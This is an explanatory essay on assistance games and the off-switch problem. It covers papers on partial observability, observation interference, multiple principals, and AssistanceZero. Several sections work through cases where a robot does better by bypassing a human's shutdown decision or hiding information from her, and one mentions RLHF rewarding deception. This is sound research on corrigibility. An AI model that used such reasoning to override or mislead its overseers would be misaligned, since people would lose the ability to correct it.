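*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human goals that people can't correct. Russell's argument works if that can't happen, and Yudkowsky's works if it can.

A proof could settle part of this. Someone would have to specify a prior and a learning rule, and show that once R had all the evidence it could get, acting on its estimate of θ would be almost as good for H as acting on the true value. R wouldn't need to learn θ exactly. For example, a household robot can be wrong about the best cleaning schedule as long as it cleans regularly. To apply to Carey's example, the proof would also have to cover errors in the program that carries out the rule.

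To test the rest, one team could build an assistant with the broadest prior it could manage, and another could secretly plant faults in it, such as a reversed sign, a missing feature or two actions with the same label. They would then order it to stop and measure how much harm it did before stopping. The assistant would need to know that people make mistakes, and it would need other ways to learn about their goals, because without those two conditions the off-switch theorem already predicts that an uncertain robot will wait.

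If assistants usually recovered from unanticipated faults before causing serious harm, this would support relying on uncertainty. If they passed their own checks and carried on, designers would need something like Carey's module and would have to test it against the same faults. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions and wrong models to future work, so their theorem doesn't predict which would happen.

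## What happens when the human errs, knows less or is several people

R can have a reason to bypass H even if its model of her is right. The off-switch theorem assumes that H knows the action's value, judges it correctly and is the only person R serves. Few real users meet all these conditions, so it matters how much of R's incentive to defer remains without them.

### Mistakes that cost different amounts

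Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out R's incentive to defer when H is noisily rational and R's belief about U follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* aims to cover any belief and any pattern of mistakes. In its model, Nature draws U and then decides whether H will try to maximise or minimise it. A mistake can be modelled as an attempt to minimise U because H has only two options, so whenever she errs she picks the one that minimises U.

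R then needs five numbers: the probability p that the action is good for H, its average value G if it is good, the average loss L if it is bad, and H's chance of deciding correctly in each case, c₊ and c₋. Then

value of acting = pG − (1 − p)L

value of waiting = pc₊G − (1 − p)(1 − c₋)L

and acting is better than waiting if

p(1 − c₊)G > (1 − p)c₋L

The left-hand side is what H would lose on average by stopping good actions, and the right-hand side is the loss she would avoid by stopping bad ones. If the value of waiting is negative, R does better to switch itself off than to wait.

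In the hotel example, cancelling the second booking is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Suppose two people each give R the wrong answer 18% of the time. The first always lets R cancel a mistaken booking, but she often clicks "OK" without reading, so she also approves 90% of cancellations of her mother's room. The second never lets R cancel her mother's room, but she refuses 22.5% of the cancellations she should allow. Waiting is worth 2.6 with the first person and 6.2 with the second, while cancelling at once is worth 2. If interrupting someone reduced the value of waiting by 1, R would ask the second person but cancel without asking the first, although they are equally accurate.

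The noisily rational model can't describe the first person, because it assumes that people make the fewest mistakes when the most is at stake.

The paper's five numbers are sufficient only if H's accuracy doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is, although the paper presents them as sufficient for any kind of irrationality. Suppose an action is worth either 1 or 9, with equal probability, and H is noisily rational with β = 1. She allows it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and almost always if it is worth 9, so waiting is worth 4.87. The five numbers give 4.33, her average accuracy times the average value (0.866 × 5), which is too low. For a person like this, R has to use its whole belief about U, as in the original paper.

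### Learning from H's choices first

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects that this model strangely treats someone who makes mistakes as someone who wants the worst outcome, and that R never learns anything about H's preferences. In the signalling version, H first sends R a set of her choices. For example, she might tell R that she prefers a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5, and make seven more such comparisons. R uses them to estimate how much she likes each amount of butter. It then considers a new recipe, and can cook it, keep to the old one or ask her.

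H is boundedly rational, which here means roughly the same as noisily rational. When she compares two recipes, a random error affects how good each one seems to her. The table shows when R should ask.

| | R is certain how much H likes each recipe | R is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| H never errs | Asking is as good as R's best alternative | Asking is always optimal |
| H sometimes errs | Asking is never optimal | It depends on how uncertain R is and how often H errs |

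Uncertainty is therefore necessary for R to defer to a boundedly rational person, but it isn't sufficient. The original off-switch game led to the same conclusion, but here R is uncertain because it learns the person's preferences from a limited number of her choices, as a real system would have to.

The paper tests this with 1,000 simulated people, each of whom makes 30 noisy comparisons. One version of R keeps only its best estimate of what the person likes, as an ordinary neural network would, and never asks. Three other versions also track their uncertainty, using approximations of varying accuracy. All three ask some of the time and make fairly similar decisions. The paper concludes that designers shouldn't build AI systems with models that ignore uncertainty. A designer could still program the first version to ask, but it would have no reason of its own to do so.

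If sending a message has a downside for H, an R that is certain will bypass her even if she never errs, because asking requires her to send another. The paper advises people who value the off switch not to penalise messages. H can't follow this advice if reading and answering R's questions really takes up her time.

### Outcomes that H can't rank

H may also be unable to tell two recipes apart. Suppose she notices a difference only if it is greater than 1. When she can't choose, the paper treats the result of asking her as a set of two possible values, one for each recipe, and subtracts a small penalty from both for her imprecision.

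For example, the old recipe might be worth 0 and the penalty 0.1. R thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the new recipe is better by 0.5, which H wouldn't notice, and a 0.2 chance that it is worse by 1.5, which she would. Cooking it without asking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.1. Asking is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 if H's indecision always leads to the new recipe, and 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 if it always leads to the old one. A cautious R uses the lower value, which is below 0.1, and so doesn't ask, while an R that uses the higher value does. The paper analyses both rules but doesn't choose between them, so a designer has to decide how R should treat H's indecision.

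The paper again concludes that R must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, but in this version the claim needs a qualification. If R is certain that the new recipe is better by 3, H will notice and approve it, so R loses nothing by asking. When R is certain, it has a reason to avoid asking only if H can't see the difference.

H may also have several standards that she can't trade off at a fixed rate, as when she had to choose between a cheap hotel and one near her mother. Again, if she never errs, no other option is better than asking her, but if she errs and R is certain, some other option is always better than asking. The paper predicts that R will defer more often when it has to learn several standards, because it will be less sure of each, but the simulations cover only one standard.

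### When R knows something that H doesn't

In all these games, H knows at least as much about her situation as R does. But an assistant that has just read a thousand of her files may know much more than she does. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues let each player observe only part of the situation.

The game begins with a random draw of the state of the world. H and R each make an observation that depends on the state, and neither sees the other's. They then have the same choices as in the original off-switch game. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. They know the rules of the game, including how likely each state is. (Nayebi's one-step theorem uses this game.)

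In their main example, H wants R to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability. She knows which version it runs, but R doesn't. R writes code for the job, and the code is equally likely to suit only version 1.0 ("legacy") or only version 2.0 ("modern"). R can see which kind it is, but H can't. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0. Otherwise, it is as follows:

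| H's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose R always waits. If H has version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so she switches R off. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she allows it. The average payoff over the four states is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

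R can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when the code is modern. H still switches R off on version 1.0 and allows the code on version 2.0. The average payoff is now (3 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that no other pair of policies does better. If R never waited, its best average payoff would be 0.5.

If R asked H about legacy code, she would make the wrong decision every time, even though she is perfectly rational and R is trying to serve her. On version 1.0, she would stop code that works, because she would fear a crash that only modern code can cause. On version 2.0, she would allow code that fails. The original theorem doesn't apply because she no longer knows what the action is worth.

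Bypassing H can also do harm if R is wrong about the payoffs. Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 wipes the disk instead of failing harmlessly, for a payoff of −20, and H knows this but R doesn't. R's policy of running legacy code without asking then gives an average payoff of (3 + 0 − 20 + 5) / 4 = −3 if H keeps allowing code on version 2.0, and −4.25 if she refuses everything. If R had always asked, she would have refused every time and the payoff would have been 0.

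### Who needs to know what

Garber and colleagues also show that if R's observation provides no information about the state beyond what H's observation provides, there is an optimal pair of policies in which R always waits for H. R's observation is then called redundant, which formally means that it is independent of the state given H's observation. If H's observation is the redundant one, there is an optimal pair in which R never waits.

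R can leave every decision to H without loss, even if H is quite unsure what an action is worth, as long as R knows nothing useful that she doesn't. The original off-switch game is a special case in which H knows U and R has no private information.

Communication can have the same effect. If R could tell H whether the code was legacy or modern, she would decide correctly in all four states, so R could always wait and the average payoff would be 2. If she told R her version number instead, R could decide correctly in all four states without waiting. Both arrangements are equally good for her in the model, but only the first leaves the decision with her. A designer who wants to keep people in control should therefore focus on getting information from the machine to the person.

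### Why more information can mean less deference

R doesn't always wait more often when H knows more. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant of the file example. H now has one of three versions, and the code is one of two types, with all six combinations equally likely.

| H's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

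Suppose H can see only the first digit of her version number. If the digit is 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses. If the digit is 2, she allows the code to run. R's best policy is to wait every time, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

If H can see the whole number, she still refuses the code on version 1.0, but it makes sense for her to allow it on version 1.1, where type B is worth +3. Her choices are now wrong for type A, which she stops on version 1.0, where it would help, and allows on version 1.1, where it does harm. R therefore runs type A without asking and waits only with type B, which raises the average payoff to 8/6, or about 1.33. If R still waited every time, the average would be 7/6, or about 1.17.

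H's extra information lets the pair run the code in a better combination of states, but only if R decides alone in some of those states. In other games, the new best combination requires R to defer to H more often. So better information for H never lowers the highest payoff the pair can achieve, but it can make R defer either more or less.

The same is true of R's information. Suppose R can fix all the bugs in H's program, which helps her if she is a novice but might do harm if she is an expert. The payoffs for few, some and many bugs are +2, +3 and +4 if she is a novice, and −4, −1 and +2 if she is an expert. She knows her own skill, and R can count the bugs. With few or some bugs, R waits, and H lets it go ahead only if she is a novice. With many bugs, R goes ahead without asking. If R has less information and can't distinguish "some" from "many", it waits less often. It goes ahead in both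 cases, risking a loss of 1 so as not to miss a possible gain of 2.

Limited communication can reduce deference in a similar way. Suppose the code is one of three types, H has one of four systems, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| H's system | Type X | Type Y | Type Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

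If R can't send H any message, it should always wait. H then allows the code only on system 4, and the average payoff is 5. If R has a light that it can turn red or green, its best plan is to show red for type X and green for type Y, and to run type Z without asking, for an average of 6.58. If R waited with type Z as well, it would have to use one colour for two types. H would then sometimes misjudge which type she had, and the average would be at most 6.5. With a third colour, R can give each type its own colour, and its best plan is again to always wait, for an average of 6.92.

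R bypasses H in the middle case because it needs its two signals for the types where a mistake would do the most harm. Garber and colleagues report that R may defer less when it has a larger but still limited set of messages, or when H has a smaller set. A designer therefore can't assume that an assistant will ask more often if it is given a warning label or a short summary.

R's decision to wait can itself be a signal. In the first file example, R asks only about modern code, so H can tell from the question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also study an H who ignores this signal. The results about information and waiting still hold, so signalling between the players isn't their only cause.

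With such a person, more information can even lower the payoff. Suppose an action is worth +1 in situation 1, either +2 or −3 in situation 2, and −4 in situation 3. The three situations are equally likely. R doesn't know which situation it is in, but only R knows whether the action would be worth +2 or −3 in situation 2, and these two cases are also equally likely. If H can distinguish all three situations, she allows the action only in situation 1, and the average payoff is 1/3. If she can recognise only situation 3, she allows the action in the other two, and R can switch itself off whenever the action would be worth −3 in situation 2. The average payoff then rises to 1/2, so R would prefer her to see less.

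Garber and colleagues ask why anyone should worry about an R that avoids shutdown when doing so maximises H's payoff. One of their answers is that the payoff in the model may leave out some of what H wants, such as being asked before anyone changes her files. They also leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. Their games last one round, and asking H carries no penalty in itself.

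### Hiding things from H

An R that would prefer H to see less may be able to limit what she observes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that can affect what a person observes. An action interferes with H's observations if R could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but gave her more information. One observation gives more information than another if the second can always be produced from the first, perhaps by adding random noise, but not the other way round.

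If R has no private information, it never needs to interfere. Suppose R installs software on a remote machine where error messages are turned off, and the installation works half the time. H decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without error messages, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If R turns the messages on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked and gets 0.5 on average, so R has a reason to reveal its own failures.

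Private information can change this. H asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a program for running calculations on graphics chips. R knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. If six versions are available and two are compatible, she has a one in three chance of picking a compatible version from the full list. If R removes the four incompatible versions, she will pick one that works. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games like this, every optimal pair of policies requires R to interfere.

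Whether this deprives H of information depends on what she knows about R. If she knows that R hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell from the short list which ones are compatible, which she couldn't tell from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, based on R's whole policy instead of a single action. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which R doesn't interfere in this sense. They also show that someone who knows R's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, which is why they speak of interference and not deception. A user who hasn't been told about the filter could easily conclude that the missing versions don't exist.

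R may also interfere to find out what H wants. Suppose H is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Both computers have ordinary processors, so R would learn only which brand she prefers from her choice. R can make one of them look like a graphics machine, see which she picks, and use what it learns to schedule her later jobs. This misleads H about the choice in front of her and counts as interference under both definitions.

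R wouldn't need this trick if H could tell it her preference, and it wouldn't need to shorten the CUDA list if it could tell her which versions were compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that, with free and unlimited communication in both directions, an optimal R never has to interfere with a rational person's observations. They doubt communication will remove the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people and machines may misunderstand each other.

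Human error provides a third reason, which applies even if nobody has private information. H has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. R can show her the full manual, which tells her which setting is better and by how much, or a summary, which tells her only which is better. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she then picks it 98% of the time, for an average payoff of 3.93. With the manual, she picks it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. The summary helps because it makes her take more care when little is at stake. The gain is less than 2%, and it would disappear if she always chose the setting she knew was better.

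Interference also has a downside. Emmons and colleagues simulate a choice between products. H can see one part of each product's value, and R can see the other part for some products. R can hide products that look bad to it, but it may hide one that H has good reason to want. The more private information R has, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

### Several people

So far H has had no reason to mislead R. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* proves that honest messages are best for her, because R is trying to maximise her payoff. The proof does not cover cases in which a random error garbles her message.

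*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people. The robot maximises some combination of their rewards, such as the total, but each person still cares about her own, so the people and the robot no longer all share the same goal.

This affects the off switch too. Suppose an action is worth +5 to Ben and −2 to Ana, and Ana controls the switch. She is rational and knows exactly what the action is worth to her, so she would stop it. An R that maximises their combined value would gain 3 by acting without letting her decide.

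Ana can also gain by misstating what she wants. Suppose R sets the heating to the average of two requests. Ana wants 22 degrees and Ben asks for 18. If she asks for 22, she gets 20, but if she asks for 26, she gets 22.

Fickinger and colleagues found the same behaviour in a grid simulation. R pooled one demonstration from each of two people and inferred a single reward from them by inverse reinforcement learning. The second person did best by taking her own favourite route when the two wanted similar things, but did better with a misleading route when they wanted different things. She aimed for twice the mix of features she wanted, minus the mix the first person had demonstrated, which is the same calculation that gave Ana 26.

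A cleverer rule for combining requests can't solve this in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that almost every voting system sometimes rewards strategic voting. Fickinger and colleagues apply his theorem to demonstrations. They call a rule straightforward if each person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. If people care little about the demonstrations compared with what R does afterwards, a rule without randomness can be straightforward only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. Allowing randomness helps little, because a straightforward rule then has to choose by lottery between rules of roughly these two kinds.

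### The price of a misleading demonstration

The theorem doesn't apply when people care enough about the consequences of their demonstrations. Ana loses nothing by asking for 26 degrees, but a demonstration can leave her worse off because she has to live with the result.

Suppose five housemates share a kitchen robot, R. Each chooses dinner on several evenings, and R takes each person's most frequent choice as their vote. R then cooks the winning dish once. Two housemates want pasta and two want fish. The fifth, Ana, values curry at 0.45, pasta at 0.40 and fish at 0.15. If she votes honestly for curry, pasta and fish tie, and R picks one of them at random, which is worth 0.275 to her on average. If she votes for pasta, it wins and she gets 0.40, so she gains 0.125 by misleading R.

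If R asked for her favourite, she would lie and say pasta. If she has to demonstrate it instead, each evening on which she chooses pasta over curry lowers her reward by 0.05. Lying is still worthwhile if there is only one evening, or if there are three and she chooses pasta on two. With five evenings, she would have to choose pasta three times, which lowers her reward by 0.15, so she does better to be honest.

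Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose everyone values her favourite at less than C and prefers it to her next choice by more than ε. If each person has more than 2C/ε turns before R acts once, each person does best by choosing honestly, whatever the others do. For Ana this gives about 18 turns, more than the five she needs in the example, because the bound has to cover the worst case.

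This protection weakens as R does more of the work. If R were going to cook the winning dish 30 times instead of once, Ana would gain 3.75 by misleading it. The lie would benefit her unless she had to choose pasta on at least 75 evenings, so R would have to watch her for about 150. A later paper with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), calls a game "collegial" if people earn a large enough share of the reward through their own actions, and shows that those actions then reveal their preferences. This condition may be hard to meet, because people usually want an assistant so that they can do less themselves.

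The benefit is modest when people have only as many turns as R. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, with three voters and three options, demonstrations remove the incentive to vote strategically in one ninth of all possible sets of preferences and never create a new one.

R may still not learn enough from honest demonstrations. If two housemates slightly prefer pasta to fish and a third can't stand pasta, R can't tell from their favourite dishes that fish would be better overall. R only has to learn the favourite when it serves one person, but with several it also has to learn how much each of them cares. Fickinger and colleagues suggest carrying out a person's choice only if she hasn't chosen it before, which pushes her to reveal her second and third choices. R then learns everyone's ranking, though not the strength of their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues prove a limit on how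 much total reward this can lose.

### What evidence about users would help

These results all come from proofs, worked examples and simulations, so they don't show how often real people are in these situations. Companies that run assistants could learn a lot about this from their records of what users approve and refuse. Independent reviewers could sample proposed actions, work out which were harmful, and measure how often users stopped the harmful ones and the harmless ones. If users miss serious harms more often than minor ones, the noisily rational model overestimates how much protection they provide, and an R with an accurate model of them would defer less than the noisily rational model predicts.

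Researchers could measure the effect of private information by showing half of the users what the assistant knew when it proposed an action. If a few sentences corrected most of their bad decisions, designers could address the file example by making assistants explain themselves. If users still decided badly after seeing the facts but experts didn't, the assistant would have a reason to bypass users that better communication couldn't remove. In a similar test, researchers could tell only some users that an assistant filters its lists, then ask all of them what they think it left out.

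Researchers could compare what people request from a shared assistant with what they choose when the choice affects only themselves. They could also vary how long the assistant keeps acting on those requests. Fickinger and colleagues' results predict that people will exaggerate more when they expect the assistant to act for longer, but people who live or work together may be more honest than the model assumes, because they have to face each other afterwards.

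## Whether assistance games can be solved for realistic tasks

Uncertainty gives R a reason to defer only if R keeps track of the goals H might have and considers them when it acts. This is easy in the hotel example, where R considers two possibilities and chooses once. An assistant that helps someone write a program or furnish a flat faces an enormous number of possible goals and thousands of choices. If nobody can compute a good policy for tasks like these, engineers will build assistants in some other way, and the theorems won't apply to those assistants.

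### Why the planning is hard

R has to plan for how H will react as well as for what she wants. In the kitchen example, H and R each have four possible actions, so R has four one-step plans. A two-step plan needs a first action and a second action for each of the four actions H might take, so there are 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 two-step plans. There are over four trillion three-step plans.

These numbers apply when H's behaviour is given. The imaginary coordinator in the original reduction to a POMDP also has to choose a rule for H, so it has about a billion possible two-step plans.

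Malik and colleagues developed an algorithm that avoids searching through H's rules by working backwards from the last step. When it reaches an earlier step, it has already computed how R would respond to each of H's actions, so it can calculate the best action for someone who wants soup and for someone who wants a sandwich without checking any other rule. They proved that the resulting policy is still optimal. In their tests, this change made exact methods several orders of magnitude faster.

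The method also works if H makes mistakes, whereas the original reduction assumed that she was perfectly rational. It only requires that the probability of her taking each action depend on how much each one is worth to her, given how R will respond, as it does for a noisily rational person.

Researchers could still solve only small problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier assistance games as having around ten possible goals or fewer, with tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid.

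### A building task with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues created a much larger game, based on the video game Minecraft. H is building a house from a blueprint that R can't see. Both can move, place blocks and break them in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. Each position is either empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The reward parameter θ is the complete house, and it has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. Each player has over 20,000 possible actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. Their shared score goes up by 1 for each correct placement or removal and down by 1 for each wrong one.

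To make the problem manageable, Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of H's behaviour and look for R's best response to it. H is then part of the environment, as in the hidden-goal model, and doesn't adapt her behaviour to teach this particular R. Under their definition, her action can depend only on the state of the world and her goal. They cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form, but in that result H's action also depends on R's belief.

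Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method in which R tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to higher scores. The resulting assistant built 0% of the house. They think PPO struggled because R had to learn to guess the goal and to act on its guesses at the same time, from a very noisy score. Most of the blocks R placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

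The best version of PPO built 7% of the house. It rewarded R only for its own actions, so it no longer solved the assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because R might gain by stopping H from placing blocks so that R could place them itself.

### Search with learned predictions

AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations, which requires it to know the rules of the game. In an assistance game, R can't simulate the future so easily, because what happens next depends on H's action and the score depends on her hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to make four predictions from everything that has happened so far:

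- which of R's actions are promising
- how much reward the pair will earn from now on
- what H will do next
- which kind of block belongs in each place

To choose an action, R runs simulations. In each one, it tries a promising action, samples H's response from its predictions, and calculates the average score over the houses it predicts she might want. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, where it uses the network's estimate of future reward. After many simulations, R favours the actions it tried most often, because the search returns more often to actions that score well.

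R stores ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 places, 11,000 numbers in total, instead of listing 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. This is enough to estimate the score for a single action, because each action changes only one place. If R thinks a stone block belongs somewhere with probability p, placing one there scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. If R looks only one step ahead, it should place the block when p is above 0.5. If H then breaks the block, R can use that as evidence to revise p and its predictions for other places.

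The network learns to make these predictions by playing with a simulated H, in games where the training program has access to the correct house. Its prior therefore comes from the houses in the training set, and its belief is a learned approximation to the result of Bayes' rule. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the network's memory of earlier steps, the share of the house that R built fell from 25% to about zero. R seems to need the history of the game to work out what H wants.

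With one simulated human, the pair finished 80% of the house on average, compared with 71% for the simulated human alone, and H's actions fell from 200 to 158. The assistant did just as well without search during the test. Search was useful mainly for training the network, which could then choose good responses to H directly, without calculating the value of each option when she acted.

### Finding a realistic human to train with

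Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour. Two chose actions mainly by how much reward the actions would bring, and one of these was approximately noisily rational, as H is in much of the theory. These two models predicted people's actions very badly. They also worked too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Assistants trained with them performed worst when paired with other models.

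Three other models imitated recordings of five people building houses. In half of the recordings, an experienced player helped. These models predicted individual actions much better, but their small errors added up, and they built more slowly than people. The last three models combined imitation with search to choose actions that were both human-like and useful. The best of these finished 44% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for people. Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant.

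The recordings covered only 18 building sessions, so fairly little human data was enough for this task. People who use an assistant for office work or medical advice vary much more in what they want and how they behave, and may be far harder to simulate.

### Comparison with other ways of training

Laidlaw and colleagues also built two assistants by methods similar to those used for current AI products. For the first, they generated 10,000 sessions with a simulated human, removed the blueprints and trained a network to predict the next action. Like the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, this assistant acts when it is confident about what the user will do next. For the second, they trained the same network further to imitate the experienced player, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how each assistant did with the final simulated human.

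| Assistant | House finished | H's actions | Share built by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts H's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an experienced helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero clearly did best, but the imitating assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human ratings of its behaviour. They explain that such ratings usually compare single responses, and it is hard to say whether moving one block left is more helpful than moving one up.

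Sixteen people then tested the assistants. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

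### Whether it accepts correction

In one example, AssistanceZero builds the walls of a house too high. When H breaks one of the extra blocks, AssistanceZero infers the correct height and removes the rest. Several participants were impressed by this kind of behaviour. Nobody programmed AssistanceZero to treat a broken block as a correction, so the example supports the claim that a machine can learn to respond to people because their actions are evidence about a shared goal.

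The evidence for this is qualitative, since Laidlaw and colleagues describe these corrections but don't measure how often R responds to one or how often it learns the right lesson. The game also has no command to stop. R responded to H, but the study didn't test whether it would obey an order that it expected to lower the score. Researchers could add a "stop" action and see whether R still follows it when the blueprint is unlike any house in the training set.

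### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee that it will work well in other games. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published algorithms with a guarantee for games made up of many one-step rounds. In each round, H has a preference and takes an action. R sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward.

R's policy is like a codebook that gives a response for each of H's actions, and H chooses the entry that suits her best. Finding the best codebook can be hard. Suppose H has two buttons and six equally likely moods. Pasta suits moods 1 to 3, curry suits moods 4 to 6, and soup suits moods 2 to 5. If R first assigns a button to the dish that suits the most moods, it chooses soup, and whichever dish it adds next leaves one mood without a suitable dish. Pasta and curry together suit all six. R could easily check every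 pair here, but with 20 buttons and 100 dishes there are over 10²⁰ combinations.

Each extra dish adds less to a longer menu, because other dishes may already suit the same moods. This property is called submodularity, and efficient methods use it to guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that R's choice of codebook has the same property, whatever the rewards are. With their algorithms, H and R earn at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall.

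The average shortfall per round shrinks as H and R play more rounds. Making it ten times smaller takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds, or only about 100 times as many if they agree beforehand on a code that H can use to send R a new codebook.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every such game unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no quick method exists. The proof uses menu problems like the one above, where guaranteeing a larger share is already known to be this hard. The result concerns the worst case, and many games are easier. In the example with six moods, even the simple method satisfied five of them, or 83%.

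In ordinary CIRL, R can't use the reward to learn what H wants. Here R sees the reward after every round, so somebody would have to report it, perhaps as a rating, and the guarantee assumes the reports are correct. H's preferences can change between rounds, but they can't depend on what the players do. If an opponent could choose the preferences in response to their play, H and R might never learn to do well. In one such game, with three preferences and two signals, they score at least one sixth of a point less per round than the best fixed pair, however long they play. No opponent chooses people's real preferences, but Russell's example of social media software shows that they can depend on what a machine does.

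### When one action reveals the goal

Some games are much easier to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies games in which H can reveal her goal with a single action without giving up any reward.

In their example, H and R have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. H goes first. She wants either a tall shape, which needs one block on top and one at the side, or a wide shape, which needs both at the side. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong block −1. Suppose R initially believes there is a 0.2 probability that she wants the wide shape.

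If R uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, it assumes that H acts as she would alone. Alone, she would have to put her block at the side to build the wide shape, but could put it at the side or on top to build the tall one. If H puts it at the side, R's estimate of the probability that she wants the wide shape rises only to 1/3, so R adds a block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts it on top, R concludes that she wants the tall shape and adds a block at the side, so she gets the tall shape either way.

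This happens whenever R's initial probability for the wide shape is below 1/3, even if R assumes that H is perfectly rational. R is uncertain about the goal and learns from H's actions, but nothing H can do will make R build what she wants.

R can do better by considering how H would act if she knew how such a robot interprets her and expected it to make occasional mistakes. She would put her block on top if she wanted the tall shape, because that would make R most likely to finish the shape correctly, and at the side if she wanted the wide shape. R can therefore take a block at the side as a clear sign that she wants the wide one.

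Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signal and H loses nothing by using it. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. But the method needs at least as many human actions as goals, and H could not show which of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses to build by placing a single block.

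The method also depends on H reasoning the way R expects. Suppose that when she wants the tall shape, she chooses between the top and the side at random. R then builds the wrong shape in half of those cases and is right 60% of the time overall, while the ordinary robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot still gives H more control, because it responds more strongly to what she does. This seems right if she uses R often enough to learn how it interprets her choices, since she can then get either shape. A first-time user might be better off with the ordinary robot.

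They call their robot corrigible because H can always get the shape she wants by choosing the right first action. This is narrower than accepting correction at any time. Once R has seen her signal, it is certain of her goal, so if she misplaced the block by accident, nothing she did afterwards would change that belief.

### Learning a reward first

Developers build most AI assistants differently, by first learning a reward function from people and then training the assistant to maximise it. *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes an early and very ambitious version of this approach, in which researchers would recover a reward function for human values by applying inverse reinforcement learning to a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet. CIRL was partly a response to the problems with this plan.

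Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the version in common use. People compare an assistant's responses, a model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce responses the model rates highly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people can be fooled into approving of unhelpful responses, which rewards deception. Judging responses one at a time also discourages the assistant from asking questions, because a question is rarely the best answer if the conversation ends there.

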